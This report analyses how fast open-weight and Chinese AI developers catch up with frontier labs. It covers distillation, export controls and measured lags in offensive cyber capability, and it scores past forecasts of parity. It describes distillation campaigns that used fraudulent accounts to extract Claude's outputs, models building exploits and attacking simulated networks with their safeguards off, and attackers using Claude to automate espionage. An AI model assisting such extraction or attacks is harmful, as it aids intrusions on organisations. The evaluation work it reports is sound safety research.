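Cloutier and colleagues write that after each new advance, other laboratories work out what the leader must have done and reproduce it in their own models. OpenAI didn't publish its training method for o1, but competitors had a good idea of where to look, because by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on having models do more computation before answering.

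DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method with R1 in January 2025. The method favours attempts that score above the average for the same problem. With this method alone, an experimental version of R1 improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult school mathematics contest. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published an improved version of the method, called DAPO, with its code and data. Using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the team scored 50% on the same contest. DeepSeek had reported 47% for its own method on that model, after twice as many training steps.

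DAPO shows how quickly others can reproduce and improve a published method, although a result on one mathematics contest is far from enough to show parity with R1. It also shows that followers now learn from one another. If American leaders published nothing more, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers could still share their methods.

The leaders publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave almost no such information. Pilz and colleagues wrote that efficiency improvements had since spread mainly through employees moving between companies. They gave no measurement of this, which would be hard to get because companies don't announce what new employees teach them.

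Anthropic's history suggests that experienced researchers help a developer catch up a great deal. Its founders had left OpenAI, where several of them worked on GPT-3, and its Claude 3 Opus became the first model to pass GPT-4 on the ECI. Mistral's founders came from Meta and DeepMind, and the company released Mistral Large within a year of its founding. Neither case shows that anyone took trade secrets. Experienced researchers know which approaches failed, and they can use that knowledge without copying any documents.

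Knowing which ideas work at full scale is valuable because experiments at that scale are expensive. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. A leader must pay to test them, but a follower that hires someone who knows the results can skip many of the failures. Even a competitor's product launch shows followers that a certain result is possible.

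### Distillation

Developers often distill their own large models, meaning they train a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and American companies generally forbid it in their terms of use. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Google reported a campaign in which people used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning.

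Anthropic published the largest figures the same month. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, claimed in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z AI. The agencies said these companies had shortened their development times and cut their costs significantly, but the advisory's summary doesn't give a number for either.

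Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese companies. Like CAISI, the accusers have an interest in American companies staying ahead. American developers also learn from Chinese ones. The same article cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

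Sixteen million exchanges would add very little to pre-training. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of a 10-trillion-token training set. They could matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use far fewer examples. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model on only about 800,000 examples from R1, and it scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest, compared with 47% from reinforcement learning alone.

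That is one of the clearest measurements of what distillation adds, but the student was small, the teacher was much stronger, and DeepSeek could use the teacher's complete reasoning. Epoch AI cites an older example that also had a small student, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT language model with 3% of the original training compute. When Moonshot trains a model nearly as good as Claude, using only the text that Anthropic lets customers see, its saving is probably much smaller than DistilBERT's, though no public study has measured it.

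The agencies' word "core" is stronger than the public evidence supports. If Anthropic's figures for its own service are complete, DeepSeek took fewer examples from Claude than it took from R1 to train one small model. It may have taken more from OpenAI, as the agencies suggest. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came so close to o1 within months, but it also cites an argument by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese developers catch up.

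Distillation makes an existing level of capability cheaper to reach, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let a developer surpass its best existing model with the same compute. A company that relied on it entirely could follow the leaders closely without ever overtaking them.

### Chips and export controls

Cheaper chips help followers much less than better methods do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year (g = 3), cheaper chips shorten the lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget from 25 months to 20. If g is 16, they shorten it by less than a month.

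Followers can also rent chips instead of buying them. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the computing for Kimi K2.5's final training run would cost about $8 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how much it used. The same calculation gives about $92 million for GPT-5. Many companies could afford the $8 million, but they would also need the staff and data to use the computing well.

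A follower can shorten its lag further by increasing its compute while it waits. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models. A developer that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and grows at that rate would match the leader's model in 11 months instead of 25 if g is 3, and in about 9 months instead of 15 if g is 6. (This doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which uses the compute that each model actually took.)

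American export controls are meant to prevent that growth. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which raises k in the formula. The resulting delay for Chinese developers depends on g. Each time the controls halve a follower's compute, they add about eight months to its lag if g is 3, but only two months if g is 60. The controls would therefore delay followers much more under the older estimates of algorithmic progress than under Scher's.

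Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute could also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers may not recognise a valuable idea until they try it at a large scale. Developers need chips to generate training data and serve customers as well. The controls could therefore hold followers back more than the formula implies.

Distillation weakens restrictions on chip exports. When a Chinese company collects Claude's answers to train its own model, it benefits from computing done on Anthropic's chips without having to import them. A government that restricts chips but leaves the outputs easy to obtain loses some of the delay it was trying to create.

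### If the leaders published nothing, restricted access or paused

Secrecy alone has not stopped followers from catching up. Leaders had largely stopped describing their methods by 2023, yet the first follower took 11.6 months to match GPT-4 and only 3.4 months to match GPT-5. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that leaders' private innovations could slow followers substantially, but that followers will keep advancing as long as the whole field shares some progress.

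If leaders could keep their methods secret indefinitely, the lag would grow every year. Suppose methods available to everyone improve efficiency sixfold a year, while a leader's private methods improve it eightfold. With compute budgets unchanged, the follower's lag would grow by about two months every year. The published lags don't show a steady rise, so any better private methods have probably leaked or been matched by other researchers fairly quickly.

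Restricting access to models could do more, because it would also cut off distillation. Suppose distillation accounts for all the extra saving needed to explain the 8.4-month lag between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6. Without it, Moonshot would have needed about 16 months if g is 6, or 27 months if g is 3. If g is 16 even without distillation, Moonshot would have needed only about 10 months. These are upper limits, since better data and errors in the estimates probably explain some of the saving.

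A restriction would also be hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models, made through legitimate accounts. If a company restricts only its newest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, followers can still learn from the models it sells to the public. To cut followers off completely, the leaders would have to give up much of the business that funds the work keeping them ahead.

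If the leaders paused training, followers would keep improving for some time. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute fixed, better methods raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, or about 7 points on the ECI. This is a little over half the frontier's normal rate. A follower 8 points behind, the average for open-weight models in early 2026, would catch up in about 14 months without any more compute. This estimate is very uncertain, since their range for progress at fixed compute implies anything from eight months to three and a half years.

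With more chips, a follower would catch up with the leaders sooner. But once it had caught up, it would have no better model to distil and could no longer learn from a competitor's success which ideas work at a larger scale. Any further progress would depend on its own research, and a company that had caught up with a tenth of the leaders' compute would have to pay for experiments that the leaders used to run first.

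## How fast cyber capability spreads, and how long that leaves to prepare

Researchers have measured the spread of hacking better than that of any other dangerous AI skill, partly because a program can check whether an attack worked. Most estimates from 2026 put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. But two closed models improved abruptly in April 2026, and a lag measured during steady progress may not show how soon others will match a jump like that.

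### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models, Z AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Of these, 18 need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years' and eight need more. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

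The other is an attack on a company's simulated network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per run and generally averaged the number of steps completed over ten runs.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, but on the network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the tasks, a lag of five months, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. That puts V4 Pro at least seven months behind in long attacks, at or beyond the upper end of AISI's overall range of four to seven months.

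The institute's earlier range of six to ten months came from unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Since then, the lag on the separate tasks has clearly shortened. The network results are weaker evidence of a shorter lag, because GLM-5.2's lag of nearly seven months is still within the old range.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry on with a long plan. AISI also did little to adapt its setup to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The network had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalize models for actions that would set off alarms.

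The open-weight models were cheaper to run than Opus, especially V4 Pro. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs don't help with a step that the model can never complete.

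### Why other estimates differ

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on the separate tasks. CAISI estimated that Z AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was around four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity capability index. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study by the research group Lyptus, gives a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

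| Open-weight model | Source | Kind of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Time horizons on seven sets of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Separate tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network | At least 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Separate tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Nearly 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several cyber benchmarks combined | 4 |
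| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | Cyber evaluation | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Lee and Barry | Cyber ECI | 6–7 |

The lag estimates vary partly because the tests differ. AISI found different lags for the same model on short tasks and on a long attack. The two estimates for GLM-5.3 may differ because they use different end dates. Z AI announced the model in August, and Epoch AI published its finding on 16 October. If Lee and Barry counted back from October, about two of their six to seven months came after the announcement, and the remaining four to five months are consistent with CAISI's estimate.

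Lyptus found that for models released since 2024, the time horizon in hacking doubled every 5.7 months. GLM-5 lagged the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so it could handle tasks about half as long as they could.

Time horizons also depend on how much computation the testers allow. When the researchers reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with a limit of 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than most of the lags in the table. If a higher token limit would have helped GLM-5 less than it helped Codex, GLM-5's true lag is longer than 5.7 months.

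### The jump in April 2026

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It counts the gains made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 among the largest it has seen. CAISI later ran both on two public benchmarks, with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
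| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and earns credit for each level of control it gains. At the highest level, called arbitrary code execution, an attacker can run any program on the target. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult puzzles from a training site for hackers.

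GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, yet Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. The gap is this large because the model GLM-5.2 had matched came out in February, before the closed models' jump in April. AISI warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in the same month, so no company was alone at that level of cyber capability for long. It is less clear whether other developers of closed models have reached it. CAISI reports that by late July four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's 32-step attack, with the two best succeeding in six and seven of their ten attempts. CAISI doesn't name the models, so all four may be from Anthropic and OpenAI.

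### Kimi K3 fell short

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to look like a possible match. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved arbitrary code execution. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder, and achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

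Those leaders probably included newer models than the April ones, since their average was well above the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was closer to the April models, but it still scored below GPT-5.5's 41%. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, reported similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but it solved none of the challenges in the firm's harder set.

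An average can understate the danger, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. One success is too few to establish the rate, and failed attempts on a real network might alert its defenders. Still, a weakly defended organisation can't rely on a model's low success rate for protection.

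### GLM-5.3 and the case for a match

GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. Z AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every gain over that model came from post-training. Its hacking skill grew faster than the company expected, and its results on exploitation tests more than doubled. A trailing developer can therefore greatly improve a model's hacking skill within about two months, without pre-training a new one.

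Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On the flaws in ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference between those rates, 12% and 14%, is small enough to be chance. On another of Anthropic's benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so on those tasks.

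Anthropic has an interest in making a free competitor look dangerous. But it also sells access to Mythos, and reporting that a Chinese company had nearly matched it is unlikely to help sales. Other results are consistent with Anthropic's comparison. Z AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two setups may have differed. CAISI's four-month lag, counted back from August, also gives April. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months fits only if it is counted back from October, because counting from August gives January or February, before the jump.

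*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z AI withheld the weights for two weeks of safety testing with selected partners. Z AI released them around the end of August, so an open-weight model probably matched Mythos Preview at writing attacks on known flaws within four to five months.

There is less evidence of a match in long attacks on networks. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The comparison shows that GLM-5.3 trailed the leaders in late 2026, but not whether it had reached their April level, because the tests weren't identical and Astra is newer than the April models.

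On some tests, followers match or beat the leaders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, which comes before building an attack. It is also close to saturation. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that a compact security model from Microsoft scored 96%.

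In November the Israeli company A Security tested models on web applications with planted flaws, built for the test so that no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run. Each application had 14 flaws, so that difference is a single flaw. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic. The results suggest that several developers have models good enough for routine work of this kind.

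### A follower that held back

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model closest to the frontier in general ability, may be further behind in hacking because Moonshot AI removed hacking data from its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. It failed twice as often as that version, but still did better than Kimi K3.

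Nobody outside the company had verified those results when it announced the model. If they are right, a developer can slow the spread of a dangerous skill without giving up general progress. It would also mean that the model's general lag of 64 days doesn't measure its lag in hacking. The slowdown may not last, because someone with suitable data could train some of the missing skill back in.

### The adaptation buffer

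The policy researcher Helen Toner, who uses the term "adaptation buffer", argues that trying to stop a dangerous capability from spreading permanently is unlikely to work, because developing it keeps getting cheaper. She argues that governments and companies should instead use the buffer to make society harder to harm before an equally capable open-weight model arrives, since nobody can enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public.

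After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But once a vulnerability is found, the software's maker must still write a fix, and then everyone who runs the software must install it.

Suppose a fix takes two months to write and another two months to reach most users. Defenders must then find a flaw at least four months before the buffer ends:

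| Length of the buffer | Time in which finding a flaw still helps |
|---|---|
| 4 months | None |
| 7 months | 3 months |
| 10 months | 6 months |

On these assumptions, shortening the buffer from ten months to seven halves the useful time, and shortening it to four leaves none. Writing or installing fixes a month faster adds as much useful time as lengthening the buffer by a month, and an organisation has more control over its own update schedule than over Z AI's release dates.

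A published fix can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Once a model like that is freely available, two months is far too long to wait before installing an important update.

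An organisation with only four months to prepare should probably concentrate on work that needs little new equipment, such as installing overdue updates, disconnecting systems that don't need to be online and checking that backups work. With seven months, it might also be able to divide its network into separately protected parts and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Replacing equipment that no longer receives fixes can take ten months or more, particularly in a hospital that can't switch it off.

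### The next jump has already happened

While followers were approaching the April level, the leaders' models became more capable. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger defences than its earlier networks and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

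Both models carried out original security research, which AISI hadn't seen in tests on its earlier simulated networks. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and the first attempt solved it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI also plans to test other companies' models.

The test was still easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines directly. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI considers its findings a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

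If the buffer for this skill began when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it would end in January 2027 with a four-month lag, in April with a seven-month lag and in July with a ten-month lag. An organisation that first heard of the danger from AISI's report in December would already have lost three months. Testing models earlier and publishing the results sooner would therefore give defenders more time, even if other developers caught up just as fast.

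The time to prepare can also end early, at least in part, if attackers gain access to the leading developers' own models. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of their operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The developer of a closed model can at least close the attackers' accounts when it discovers such a campaign.

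### What open-weight models offer defenders

Open-weight models also help defenders. AISI notes that an organisation can adapt one and run it without sending data to the model's developer. This privacy matters to a company that wants to search its own secret code for flaws. The developer also can't change or withdraw the model while people depend on it. Moonshot argues that these models help more organisations inspect their software, including older systems that receive little attention.

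Low prices make searching for software flaws practical for more organisations. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. Infosecurity Magazine cautions that a full scan would cost more, because these figures exclude exploring the application and reporting the results.

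Z AI says GLM-5.3 helped Chinese security teams find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one dating from 1981. When the company announced the model, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of them. Security teams normally keep a flaw private while the software's developers write a fix, but a backlog of that size suggests that flaws are being found faster than developers can fix them.

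Supporters of open release also cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that the benefit to defenders was overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A software company with a skilled security team may gain more from a cheap model than its attackers do, but a hospital that installs updates slowly gains little from a model that finds more flaws. More time to prepare would probably help such organisations more than free access to the model.

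### Biology

No comparable series of measured lags appears to exist for biology. SaferAI's estimated lag of a few months for GLM-5.2 covers hacking and biology tasks together. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. But CAISI scored the answers for willingness and detail, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show the extent of the model's biological knowledge. AISI says its cyber lags can't be applied to other skills.

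Written questions also leave out laboratory work, where a model's advice may fail because the person following it lacks practical skill. A program can check within seconds whether a hacking attempt worked, but testing whether a model helps someone in a laboratory takes people, equipment and weeks. Preparing for biological misuse would probably take longer too, since a company can distribute a software fix in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best. A lag of four to seven months would therefore leave defenders even shorter of time in biology than in cybersecurity.

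## How forecasts of parity have fared

Policy can depend on when people expect followers to catch up. In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued that American developers could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up, although its models have consistently been months behind in a year of evaluations.

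Many predictions of parity don't specify a model, test or date, so nobody can score them. Most of the scorable predictions that followers would catch up with the frontier itself have been wrong. Elon Musk made the clearest prediction about a single named model, but followers matched that model sooner than he predicted.

### Predictions from 2022 to 2024

Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities is unusual in giving probabilities for its forecasts. He was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, then the top three developers of language models, would on average publish less openly than in the previous three years. He was 65% confident that Google would open-source fewer of its best language models. A few months later, OpenAI withheld almost all technical detail about GPT-4, and Google has kept its Gemini models closed. Whether the forecast about Google came true is a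 judgement call, because Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. If both predictions came true, Cottier's scores are 0.09 and 0.12, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Two forecasts are too few to show skill. Neither was about how fast followers would catch up, and a reader who inferred from them that catching up would soon take longer would have been wrong.

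In early 2023 David Friedberg, an investor and co-host of the All-In podcast, predicted that rivals to the leading language models would emerge "faster than we realize", according to All-In Predictions (2025), a website that scores the hosts' forecasts. He didn't say how fast people expected rivals to emerge, so no outcome could have proved him wrong.

In February 2024 his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya predicted that OpenAI's models and open ones such as Llama and Mistral would reach the same quality in six to nine months, between August and November. All-In Predictions rates this as broadly right because open models had matched GPT-4o on the main academic benchmarks. That was fair in August, when Llama 3.1 405B was within half a point of GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But on 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview, which scores about eight points higher, so his prediction was right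 only for the first six weeks of its window.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that Meta expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry, TIME reported. This was a stronger forecast than parity. No Llama model took the lead, and Meta's new flagship models are called Muse rather than Llama.

The same article covered Epoch AI's estimate that open models were about a year behind, and suggested that the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 openly. The gap did shrink within about two months, but because of DeepSeek's R1, and the gap has since grown again. Epoch AI later reported an average gap of three months, but it measured the gap differently, so that figure doesn't clearly confirm the forecast.

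### A straight line to 3 December 2026

The most precise forecast of parity came from Dborin (2026) in *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword. He calculated, about six months in advance, that the lag of open-weight models would reach zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by counting back to when a score was first reached. This lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024. He fitted a straight line to it and extended the line to zero, but he didn't trust the resulting forecast, because his average lag over 18 measures was flat at just under five months. He wrote that, depending on the measure, one would predict parity by Christmas or a steady lag that might even be growing.

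On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on the Progress Index, by Raschka's count. Amazon's Ergo, released that week, was further behind.

Dborin used the Intelligence Index, so the fairest check uses it too. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the version current in October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Counting from then, Kimi was 43 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 72 days behind on 3 December.

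A forecaster could also have assumed that the lag would stay at Epoch AI's average for the year so far, which Edwards and Emberson (2026) had just published in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The table compares the three forecasts with both measurements.

| Forecast for 3 December | Predicted lag | Error on the Intelligence Index (2.4 months measured) | Error on the Progress Index (3.1 months measured) |
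|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through past lags | 0 | 2.4 months | 3.1 months |
| No change from Epoch AI's average | 4 months | 1.6 months | 0.9 months |
| Dborin's flat average over 18 measures | Just under 5 months | About 2.5 months | Just under 2 months |

The forecast of no change did best on both, though the comparison is rough because the three forecasts use different tests and rules. The straight-line forecast came closer than its error suggests, because without the Claude 5.5 models that Anthropic released in September, Kimi would have been ahead of every closed model on the Intelligence Index on 23 October, when Moonshot AI put it on sale.

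### Why a line through past lags fails

A trend in lags depends heavily on the last few points. On yaroslavvb's figures for the same index, the lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in mid-September 2026. GLM-5.2 followed in June with a lag of 3.4 months. A line from DeepSeek-V3 to GLM-5.2 reaches zero in late March 2027, so ending the line at a model from two months later delays the projected date of parity by about six months. Adding GLM-5.2 would also shift a line fitted to all the points, but by less.

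More fundamentally, extending the line to zero assumes that followers can keep catching up at the same rate as the gap closes. If the lag shrinks by 0.4 months every month, followers cover 1.4 months of the leaders' progress each month. They can do this only while the leaders are far enough ahead to learn from. Continued below zero at the same slope, the line would put open-weight models almost five months ahead of closed ones by December 2027.

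Parity also ends whenever a leader releases a better model, and the lag is then counted from that release. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public, and that the new Claude model scored 69.9% on a software engineering test, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 had matched GPT-4o two years earlier, in December 2024, but OpenAI had already moved on to o1. To keep its lag at zero, a follower would have to match each new leading model on the day it came out.

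Because new models raise scores in jumps, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each group's scores and compare the curves. This requires the forecaster to state how fast each group will improve. But the resulting forecast can still depend on followers improving at a catch-up pace with nobody ahead of them. This is true of Mozilla's trend lines, which would have open models overtaking closed ones by about August 2027.

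### When China would have a model like Fable 5

In June 2026 Musk predicted on X that a Chinese model of the same class as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would probably arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, the founder of Z AI, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* (2026). Both men run or own companies that compete with Anthropic, and neither named a test for whether a model is in the same class.

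Axios reported that the American lead was usually estimated at six to 12 months. Counted from Fable 5's release in June 2026, that gives a range of December 2026 to June 2027, which Musk's date fitted. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported that on 9 July Musk still thought no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 a week later.

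| What "Fable 5-class" could mean | First Chinese model to qualify | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Beats Fable 5 in Arena's front-end coding tests | Kimi K3 | July 2026 |
| About equals the earlier Mythos Preview at building attacks on known flaws | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 |
| Scores at least as high as Fable 5 on the Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, if not an earlier model | October 2026, with weights in November |
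| Matches or beats Fable 5.1 on every test its developer reports | None | Not by early December 2026 |

The third reading is the most sensible because it covers many skills and uses an outside tester. By that reading, Musk's forecast was at least two months too late and Tang's was right, although a competitor of Tang's built the model.

The last row sets a higher bar than either man's prediction, but it shows how widely models in the same "class" can differ on individual tests. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), gives Moonshot's full results, which cover 40 tests on which both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 have scores. Kimi did better on 28 but was far behind on some of the others, such as Program Bench, where it scored 31.5% to Fable's 53.5%. It also trailed on ExploitBench, with 74.7% to 83.0%. Its ExploitBench score is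 still well above the 57% that the US government's testers measured for Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model has probably passed the original Mythos on that test, unless the two setups differed a great deal.

A loosely worded forecast of parity would have counted as correct almost immediately. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported on 30 June that a Chinese model rivalled Mythos, but only at spotting vulnerabilities.

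Forecasts about a finished model are much safer. On 24 October Franzen wrote that Kimi K3.1 Pro would almost certainly become the top open-weight model when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it did. Outsiders had already tested the model, so the forecast could fail only if Moonshot didn't release the weights as promised or a rival released a better open-weight model first.

### How to write a question that resolves cleanly

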